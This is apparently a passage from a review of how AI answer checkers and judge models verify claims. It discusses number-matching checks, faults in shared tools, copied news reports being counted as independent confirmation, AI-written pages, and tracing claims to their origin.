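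Mistral gave 14 wrong answers that passed even the check against the original passage, so their figures must appear somewhere in it, perhaps for a different year or a different line of the accounts. Matching numbers is therefore a weak test, even with a good source. *Beyond fabrication* reports a similar result for papers by AI agents. A program that only looked for each number in the agents' files accepted 87% of the untraceable claims in one sample and 95% in another. Follow-up questions should cover what a figure measures as well as whether it appears in the source.

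Asking the model the same question several times did not protect against a misleading source. Rajpurohit and colleagues had Mistral answer each question five times. When the passage was altered, accuracy fell from 50% to zero, but the answers agreed with one another 59% of the time, compared with 55% for the original passage.

Both models are small and the samples are modest, so a current model might produce quite different rates. For the check against the original, the researchers supplied the correct passage. A real checker would have to find it, so 77% and 90% are upper limits on what such a check could catch with these models. The test with altered passages also provides almost no evidence about false alarms, because almost none of the answers were right. In practice, a checker might reject a right answer because it was rounded or because the company had later revised the figure.

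### When the fault is in a shared tool

Sometimes the problem is in the software that reads the source, not the source itself. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found that when a tool's output left out important limits, such as how much the tool had searched, agents often made unsupported claims, and checkers that saw the same output usually accepted them.

Rajpurohit and colleagues found a related fault in their own system. When they asked it how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, it gave figures for a competitor, AMD, because one component had loaded a sample file instead of NVIDIA's accounts. The system's automatic check compared the numbers in the answer with notes computed from the same file, so every number matched. A question about Alphabet also produced an answer based on the AMD file, and that answer passed the check too.

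A different model would have received the same wrong notes. It might have noticed that passages about game consoles don't fit Alphabet, but it could not have found the right figures in the file. Rajpurohit and colleagues propose checking that every note belongs to the company in the question and fetching each figure again from the original filing, separately from the copy the writer used.

This remedy works only to the extent that the second route is separate. Two tools with different names can depend on the same database or the same page-reading software. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that groups of agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may supply far less independent information than you would expect from their number.

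### Many pages with one origin

A second page that supports a false claim may be a copy of the first. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers that had passed a test of correctness, all from Yuanbao, a search assistant by the Chinese company Tencent. In 85 of them (33%), several cited pages could be traced to too few independent origins. The copying did no harm there because the answers were right, but the same citations would make a wrong answer look equally well supported. The figure is for one service and may differ for others.

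Copies matter because each independent source should raise our confidence quickly, and a copy should not. In an invented example, a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a source supports it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Each independent source that supports the claim multiplies the odds by four. After three, the odds are 64 to 1, so the claim is about 98% likely to be true. If two of the three copied the first, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. A checker that treats all three as independent would estimate the risk of error at under 2% when it is 20%.

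Many pages are only partly independent, because they copy some facts and check others. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a discount for reports that share an origin, using the same formula that reduced three frontier judges to about 1.4 independent votes. By that formula, three reports with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 sources, which would make the claim in the example about 89% likely to be true. The correlation is hard to estimate, because it is rarely clear how much of a page is copied.

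News outlets often publish copies of the same story. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 closely matched an article from another outlet. In a labeled sample of 150 matching pairs, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner and 22 were licensed from elsewhere. Another 27 were false matches, mostly caused by standard text such as login pages. The true share of copied articles is probably higher than 18.9%, because the 200,000-article sample left out many matching articles and the software couldn't recognize thorough rewrites.

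### Do judges count copies as confirmation?

Metales and colleagues showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, with reports from invented news outlets. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted.

| Judge | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports and a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
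| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies as strong confirmation, and a note about the shared source made no clear difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim backed by even one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less affected by exact copies, and its rise from 64% to 76% may be due to chance. But it accepted every claim presented in three different wordings. Different wording is poor evidence of separate reporting, since anyone can reword an article.

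The people were invented, so the models couldn't have known the truth about them, and they accepted true claims at nearly the same rates as false ones. The table therefore shows how repetition affects a judge that has no other evidence. The effect was weaker for facts that the models already knew.

Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected when it saw the note. It rejected every claim, including the true ones, although it had accepted most claims with a single report. Three copies of a report should count as much as one, not less. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) also describes instructions about copies that reduced the weight given to evidence that was not a copy. A warning to the judge can therefore reduce missed errors but also add false alarms.

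Even a judge that recognizes that two sources share an origin may still count them as independent support. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical research, where one clinical trial often leads to several papers. One claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. GPT-5.5 first saw the main paper from a trial called STRIVE. Asked which of two further papers came from a different trial, it chose correctly all ten times. Asked in separate calls to weigh a later STRIVE paper as additional evidence, it counted the paper as independent support all five times. The same happened with two other medical claims.

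Telling GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial before combining them fixed this error. On two further claims, the error went from four calls in five to none, and the model still gave credit to a trial that was independent. Other models had mixed results, and five medical claims are too few to estimate a general rate. But as with the late Rook shipment, a checker can have the decisive fact and still fail to use it. A system that has traced two papers to one trial should combine them before the judge counts sources.

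### Removing the copies

Metales and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't rely on the judge's understanding. Their software groups reports that appear to be copies and shows the judge only the earliest one from each group. To detect rewrites, it counts a later article as a copy if less than 40% of its names, dates, numbers and quotations are missing from the earlier one.

The researchers inserted claims into real news articles and had phi4 judge them. Phi4 accepted 57% of the false claims that spread through copies when it saw all the reports, and 9% when it saw only one report per group. For false claims that spread through AI rewrites, the share fell from 67% to 14%, or from 67% to 34% if the rewriter also added invented details. The share of true claims that phi4 accepted fell only from 51% to 49%, though for Llama 3.2 it fell by ten percentage points. The result for plain copies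 makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had used the same kind of text matching to find those copies.

The method recognized 91% of phi4's rewrites in a separate test, but only 11 of 63 real articles that journalists had based on the same source. Journalists usually add their own names and figures, so their articles look independent even when the central claim comes from a single source. Removing copies also did not help when two outlets agreed to publish the same false claim without copying each other.

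### Pages written by AI

AI-written pages may make this problem worse, since a model can easily produce any number of rewrites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that about 16% of the pages that AI search engines cited and the researchers could retrieve were probably AI-generated. For Microsoft's Copilot, the share was 27.8%. These labels are based on classifying the text, so some are probably wrong.

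Search engines can favor AI-written pages. In an experiment reported in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), 67% of the pages in a collection were AI-written, but they made up more than 80% of the search results. Answers remained about as accurate as before, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed that the sources had become less varied.

An AI-written page isn't necessarily wrong, and these figures don't show how often such pages repeat or cite one another. But if a website had published an article based on a chatbot's answer about Germain, a checker looking for a second source could have mistaken the article for one.

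### Asking where a claim came from

A checker can try to avoid copies by asking where a page got its information. For a vaccine's efficacy, it could ask which trial the page cites, whether the trial's own report contains the figure, and whether a different trial found something similar. For Velling's earliest paper, it could look at her CV, which doesn't depend on what the profile site indexed.

Models vary greatly in how well they judge an answer's use of sources. Zhao, Hao and colleagues built a test of 1,160 cases in which a model has to decide whether an answer's sources support it, whether they have separate origins and whether the answer deals properly with any conflict between them. Open models without special training gave exactly the right overall label in 22% to 87% of cases. Training raised a small 4-billion-parameter model from 38% to 84%. These scores cover all the decisions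 together, so they don't measure how well a model traces origins. The labels also cover only how well an answer uses its sources, not whether it is true, and sources with separate origins can still make the same mistake.

Tracing a claim to its origin can also fail, because many pages name no source and others cite one that is behind a paywall or no longer online. Even when the tracing succeeds, the original source can be false. Germain's article is the original source of his ranking, so a checker that traced every copy back to it would have found a perfect match. The checker should be suspicious because Germain wrote about himself on his own site and nobody else had recorded the contest.

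Requiring two separate origins for every claim would reject many true ones. A company's own filing, for example, is often the only origin for its quarterly revenue. In one of Metales and colleagues' simulations, half of the true claims had a single origin, and a rule that required two rejected all of those. The rule also accepted 57% of the false claims that spread through copies, because the software missed some copies and counted them as separate origins. A single origin should therefore lower confidence in a claim by an amount that depends on the kind of source.

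To trace a figure to its source, a checker has to read one page to learn which to open next. This is difficult for DeepVerifier because it writes all its questions in advance. It could have the answering agent do the tracing by asking, "Does the original source of this figure support it?" Or it could write each question after reading the last reply, as some fact-checking systems do. Either change would take more searches per claim, so a checker with limited searches would have to save them for the claims the answer depends on most.
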